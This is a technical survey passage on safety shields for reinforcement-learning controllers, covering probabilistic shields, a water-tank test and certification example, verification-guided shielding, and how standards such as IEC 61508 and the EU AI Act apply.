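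Small risks can add up here too. With $N=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a controller that has a 99 per cent chance of staying inside the set at each step may have a 63 per cent chance of leaving it within 100 steps. For longer horizons, Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a controller may lose the guarantee if it freely combines actions that the shield lists as safe at different stages.

They tested the method on a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds. Over 30 runs with each learning algorithm, the results were:

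| Learner | Fully safe runs, no shield | Fully safe runs, shield | Reached the goal, no shield | Reached the goal, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

SARSA reached the goal less often with the shield, probably because climbing the hill takes momentum and the shield held the car back near the edge of the safe set. Even with 30 safe runs out of 30, the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as about one in seven, at 99 per cent confidence. The experiment also used a tuning parameter to set the statistical margin, rather than the confidence level in the theory, so it is better evidence that the shield is useful than that its guarantee holds.

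### A backup policy and an allowance for each step

The method in *RECREG* trains two policies at once. The task policy pursues the reward, and the backup policy only tries to avoid violations. The shield lets the task policy act if switching to the backup policy immediately afterwards would keep the risk below the limit for that step. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

The allowances $\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$ add up to no more than $\varepsilon$, the permitted risk for the whole run, so the total risk stays within that limit. If the permitted risk is 5 per cent and a run lasts 100 steps, each step could get 0.05 per cent. For runs without a fixed end, the allowances can shrink, for example from 3 per cent at the first step to 0.8 per cent at the second and 0.03 per cent at the tenth. Equal shares are usually too cautious. A less cautious rule subtracts only the immediate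 risk of each action from the permitted risk and carries the remainder forward. The guarantee also requires that the backup policy alone can meet the limit from the start.

*RECREG* compares this method with ProbShield, an earlier shield that divides a budget among the possible next states. Both had the exact probabilities:

| Task | Required safety | *RECREG*, safety | ProbShield, safety | *RECREG*, reward | ProbShield, reward |
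|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Grid with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.966 |

Two of the safety figures fall just short of the requirement, but within the reported margins of error. The simpler method earned more reward on every task, even though budget splitting is better in theory. A controller shielded by ProbShield must learn both how to act and how to distribute its budget, and the number of possible distributions grows quickly with the number of actions and next states.

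### When the guarantee starts

If the probabilities are known, the guarantee in *RECREG* holds from the first step of training. If the method has to estimate them during training, the guarantee holds only after the controller has tried every action in every state about

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2|S|\,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta}$$

times, up to a constant factor. Here $H$ is the number of steps within which a danger shows itself, $\varepsilon'$ is the precision required, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the check is wrong. With 100 states, four actions, a horizon of 10 and values of 0.01 for both $\varepsilon'$ and $\delta$, this comes to about a billion trials of each action in each state. It's a worst-case bound, and in small simulated environments the method nearly always reached the required safety by the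 last 100 episodes of training. But the trials must include the very actions that a good shield would block. A third version, which estimates the risks without building a model, guarantees safety only in the limit.

By contrast, too little data makes Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield stricter, or prevents it from existing, but doesn't make it less safe than guaranteed. The drawback is that someone has to collect the data before training begins.

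| Method | Needed before training | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shield | The possible transitions | From the first step |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Samples of every action in every state, and the possible transitions or their minimum probability | From the first step, with the chosen confidence |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Known functions for the model and a small safe set to start from | From the first step in the starting set, and in a larger set once fresh data certify it |
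| *RECREG*, exact | All the probabilities | From the first step |
| *RECREG*, estimated model | A horizon within which dangers show themselves | After enough trials of every action in every state |
| *RECREG*, no model | The same horizon | In the limit |

Other methods also learn to estimate risk without a complete model. *ProSh* (2025) enforces safety during training, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it has learned the backup policy's risk, and its theory mainly covers plants without randomness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from a shield that looks only one step ahead to learn whether a whole manoeuvre is likely to end safely. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer without reducing task performance.

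Engineers often know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimating the probabilities while the controller explores. They have to decide when to recompute the shield and how much exploration to give up for safety. If a worst-case shield exists, it can protect the controller in the meantime, since it needs only the list of possible transitions. But the controller then collects no data on the actions the shield blocks, whose risk the engineer most needs to know.

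## Testing, certifying and monitoring a shielded controller

A shield's proof applies to a model of the plant, so someone still has to decide whether to run the real plant with the shield. As an example of the gap between the two, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but can't make a vision system classify an object correctly.

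The proof takes for granted that the model includes everything the plant does, that the sensors report the true state, that the shield answers in time, and that the running code matches the computed shield. The table suggests a test for each, with pass criteria for the water tank:

| Taken for granted | Test | Pass criterion | Sign of trouble in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is complete | Replay plant records through the abstraction | No unexplained departure at any level the shield allows | A move outside the model, or flows close to their limits |
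| The sensors are right | Inject offsets, frozen readings and delays | Fallback starts before the true level reaches a limit | Two sensors disagree by more than their combined error |
| The shield is fast enough | Time it on the plant's own hardware under full load | The slowest answer takes less than half the time available | Any late answer |
| The code is right | Compare it with the computed table in every state | No difference | The log contains an action that the table forbids |

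### Replaying plant records

A tester checks the tank's abstraction by running old records through it one second at a time. Someone has to explain every change in level that the model doesn't allow. Deleting odd readings as noise doesn't help, because the running shield will receive the same noise. If the cause can't be removed, the engineer has to widen the model to allow the change and compute the shield again.

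Records that show no departures from the model are weaker evidence than they seem. A year of one-second records contains 31.5 million steps. But if departures happen at random at a constant rate, a year with none rules out only rates above 4.6 a year, with 99 per cent confidence, so one departure every twelve weeks would still be possible.

The records also cover only what the previous controller did. If it kept the tank between 30 and 70 litres, they contain no information about the flows at 93 litres, so the tester needs supervised runs near both limits. A physical argument is better still, because if the pump and pipe can't deliver more than 2 litres a second, the model's limit doesn't depend on the records.

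### Injecting sensor faults

If the level sensor reads 1 litre too low, the shield allows the valve to open at a true level of 94 litres, and the tank may overflow three seconds later. If the error can be up to $e$ litres in either direction, the highest level for opening the valve has to fall from 93 to $93-e$, and the lowest level for closing it has to rise from 4 to $4+e$.

A frozen reading is more dangerous because it is consistent with the model. The real level can stay constant while the valve is open, so a sensor stuck at 50 litres never contradicts the model. The shield keeps allowing the valve to stay open, and the tank may overflow after 25 seconds. A valve that jams open can soon be detected, because the level rises when the model rules out a rise.

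Detecting the frozen sensor requires a second one to compare it with, preferably of a different type. If the alarm sounds only when the two readings differ by more than 2 litres, a sensor frozen at 97 litres won't trigger it until the tank is about to overflow. The shield's limits therefore also need a margin for this 2-litre difference.

Testers check the effect of delays by holding readings back for longer and longer. A shield designed for delayed readings is safe only up to the delay in its model. Every reading should therefore carry a time stamp, and the plant should switch to its fallback once a reading is older than the model allows.

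### Checking the code and its speed

The tank's game has 600 ordinary states and two valve settings, so a test program can compare the running code with the computed table in all 1,200 cases. It should also test the function that converts readings into states, especially at the boundaries. For example, 93.9 litres and 94.0 litres must lead to different answers.

The table itself might be wrong. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have found bugs in several verification tools. It proposes that a fast, unverified tool produce a certificate along with its answer, and that a small, formally verified program check the certificate. It describes certifying synthesis tools as an open problem, partly because the controllers these tools generate tend to be very large.

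For an ordinary safety game, though, the winning region can serve as the certificate. A separate program has to confirm that:

1. the starting state is in the region;
2. no state in the region breaks a rule;
3. every state has at least one allowed action;
4. every allowed action leads back into the region, whatever the environment does.

This check takes a single pass and is much simpler than computing the region. It proves that the shield is safe for the model, though not that it blocks as little as possible. It also can't catch a mistake in the formulas, since both programs use them. Someone who did not write the formulas should review them against the plant's original requirements.

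Testers should look for the shield's slowest response, because a shield with a low average response time can still miss a deadline. A table lookup takes nearly the same time in every state, but a shield that calls a solver may occasionally take much longer. A separate timer should start the fallback if the shield doesn't respond by the deadline.

### Driving the shield with bad proposals

Random actions, which the hybrid-systems study used in its million test episodes, test a shield harder than a good controller does, but they seldom push the plant against a limit for long. A tester should therefore also run the shield with a controller that proposes a forbidden action whenever one exists, under the worst flows the plant can produce. The shield passes if no rule is broken and it always has at least one allowed action.

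Testing a learned controller alone can miss unsafe behaviour. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 controllers to steer a simulated particle around obstacles and examined the best five. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs for which each would behave unsafely. A further experiment recorded collision rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If these are shares of trials, a controller with a rate of 0.33 per cent has a 72 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

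With a shield, the collisions stopped. The shield replaced 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. This intervention rate is worth tracking after the plant starts up. A rise may mean that the plant has changed or that retraining has made the controller worse. A sudden fall may be an improvement, or it may mean that the shield is receiving a frozen reading or is no longer connected.

Suppose the shield replaced 8 per cent of actions during acceptance testing. If decisions were independent, 1,000 of them would include about 80 replacements on average, and very rarely fewer than 54 or more than 106. Consecutive decisions in a plant are usually related, so alarm limits are better set from the variation between normal days.

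### Fallbacks and handover

If the tank's level changes in a way the model rules out, the system should switch to the fallback at once, even if the new level looks harmless, because the shield's limits depend on assumptions about the flows that have just proved wrong. If the plant has left the winning region, no action is guaranteed to prevent a violation, and the fallback can only make one less likely or reduce the damage.

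A fallback may also be safe only for a while. Closing the tank's valve prevents an overflow, but at full consumption a tank with 50 litres runs dry in 50 seconds, and an operator may not respond by then. A separate switch should therefore turn off the heater when the water is low, so that an empty tank interrupts the supply but does not burn out the heater.

Process plants usually have a further layer of protection, a safety instrumented system, which shuts down equipment when a measurement passes a limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511 series covers these systems (IEC, 2026). For the tank, the system could be a float switch that closes a second inlet valve.

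The shield and the float switch need different limits. The original shield lets the water reach 99 litres, so a switch at 97 would trip in normal operation, while a switch at 99 would act too late. The engineer can compute the shield for a 96-litre tank instead, so that it stops the valve from opening when the level is above 89 litres and keeps the level at 95 or below. If the float switch trips at 97 and the second valve closes within a second, the tank won't overflow as long as the inflow stays below 3 litres a second, which is one and a half times the maximum in the model. This reduces the usable capacity by 4 litres.

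This protection is of little use if it shares a level sensor with the shield, because one fault would disable both. The IEC has drafted new requirements on such common cause failures for the hardware part of its general safety standard.

To test the handover, testers should disconnect the level sensor at the worst moment for this shield, at 93 litres with the valve open, and measure how long the alarm takes to reach a person. Automatic repair of the specification might later produce a new shield, but the fallback has to work in the meantime. When control returns to the learned controller, the shield's memory must be correct again. For the tank, leaving the valve unchanged for three seconds is enough to reset the shield's timer.

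### Verification-guided shielding

Some shields need far more computing time than the controllers they protect. In the particle experiment, a shield with 1,000 temporal logic formulas checked every action, and episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without it. Yet at least 89 per cent of the checks changed nothing. Corsi and colleagues therefore prove that the learned controller is safe for some inputs and run the shield only for the others:

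1. A program called ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs into regions and samples each one. It splits regions further where that might separate safe inputs from unsafe ones.
2. Marabou, an exact verification tool for neural networks, checks the regions that looked safe. It either proves that no input in a region leads to an unsafe action or finds one that does.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which the particle task had about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, so the shield may run more often than necessary.
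4. A solver can describe the merged regions with a compact formula. This made the experiments slightly slower, so the reported savings don't include it.
5. During operation, the shield runs only if the current input lies in one of the unsafe regions.

The second experiment used a robot that finds its way without a map. The table gives the range over five controllers for each task:

| | Particle | Robot without a map |
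|---|---|---|
| Decisions that used the shield | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time with the shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time with the guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

The proofs for the particle took about two hours per controller on a computing cluster. The researchers did no such proofs for the robot, so its largest savings have only a probabilistic guarantee.

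The method reduces average computing time but doesn't help with a strict deadline, because in an unsafe region the shield takes as long as before, plus the time needed to identify the region. The method also ties the safety proof to one version of the neural network, so engineers must verify the regions again after every retraining. With an ordinary shield, the proof still holds after the controller is retrained.

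Marabou relates one input to one output, so it can check the three-second rule, which refers to the past, only if the network's input includes the tank's valve timer. The program that compares the plant with its model has to keep running even while the shield is off, or a departure from the model in a "safe" region would go unnoticed.

The time saved matters only if the shield is slow. The tank's table lookup is so fast that this method would probably take more time than it saved.

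### IEC 61508 and its third edition

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions. Its current second edition (IEC, 2010) requires a hazard and risk analysis, a documented process covering the system's whole life, and a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 for each safety function, where 4 is the strictest.

Testing can't replace a proof because these levels are so strict. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that with 99 per cent confidence would take about 52 years of operation without a failure. For software, the standard therefore relies mainly on prescribed development and verification techniques.

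Most shields belong in the continuous-use category. A conventional protection system may go for years without acting, but a shield that replaces 8 per cent of the decisions of a controller that decides once a second acts 288 times an hour. This is another reason a certifier will want to know the intervention rate.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI above SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices. A third edition is nearly finished. The IEC lists voting on its first part as closed on 13 November 2026 and the document as still in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

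The new edition divides the software loosely called AI into technology classes. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* applies the standard directly to class I, while class II must also meet ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft of the software part, also on a BSI page, contains requirements for support tools, including design and testing tools. A synthesis tool seems to be one of these, so the engineer should expect to justify its use. The separate check of the winning region would help with that.

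### TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes AI used inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. A shield fits the last category well if engineers wrote its model and rules, but it is harder to classify if its model comes from data, because its safety then depends partly on what a program has learned.

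The report offers guidance, and its successor, TS 22440, will add requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, the first part of TS 22440 again includes safety functions "based on non-AI technology" that protect a system using AI, and is meant for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026.

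Commenting on TR 5469 in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) points out that how to verify the learned component itself is still an open question. A shield partly avoids this question by moving the safety function to a component that engineers can verify.

### Railway software

In 2022, Seisenberger and colleagues wrote that the European railway standards at the time did not in general allow AI-based systems to be certified. They suggested building a safety shield around learned components. EN 50716, the current software standard, lists AI and machine learning in its table of software architecture techniques. At "basic integrity", the level for software below SIL 1, it makes no recommendation for or against them.

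A working group is preparing an amendment with examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical and clearer rules on AI in support tools, according to plans quoted in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*. These plans suit the German design, in which a learned dispatcher sends requests to a separate interlocking. The interlocking can meet the strict requirements for safety software, while the dispatcher stays outside the safety function.

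### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and narrowed the term "safety component", on which the high-risk label often depends:

| System | Where the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, and other uses in Annex III | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
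| Safety components of products such as lifts, in Annex I, Section A | AI Act, with the product's own safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery, now in Annex I, Section B | Machinery Regulation, after the Commission adds AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in railways, also in Section B | Railway law, once it includes corresponding requirements | No single date |

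Under the new text, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems meant only to optimize performance have no safety function. A learned controller that saves energy in a water tank therefore doesn't qualify by its purpose. It could still qualify by the effects of its failure, but the definition doesn't specify whether to judge those effects with or without the shield. An engineer who wants to argue that the shield makes the controller's failures harmless needs evidence that the shield works independently of the controller.

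The shield's purpose is plainly safety, but it is not obvious that it counts as AI. The amended Act's list of AI types for certification bodies includes symbolic AI and systems "based on search and optimisation", and a tool computes a shield by searching a game built from logical rules. If regulators read the list broadly, the shield would legally be an AI safety component, even though the safety engineer's argument treats it as a conventional one. The manufacturer should settle this with the certification body before building the system.

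### What to put in the safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. A shield gives this argument a clear structure. Engineers derive a formula from each hazard and compute a winning region from the formulas, and a separate program checks that region. The record of the realizability check also shows which requirements conflicted and who decided which one should yield. An inspector can examine all of this without understanding the neural network.

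The model is usually the weakest part, and the published scopes of the standards don't cover how much evidence is enough to trust one or how to relate a probabilistic shield to a SIL. If each run lasts an hour, a shield that limits the risk of a violation to 1 per cent per run permits a thousand times the failure rate allowed at SIL 1. Such a shield can reduce how often a conventional protection system has to act, but it can't replace that system.
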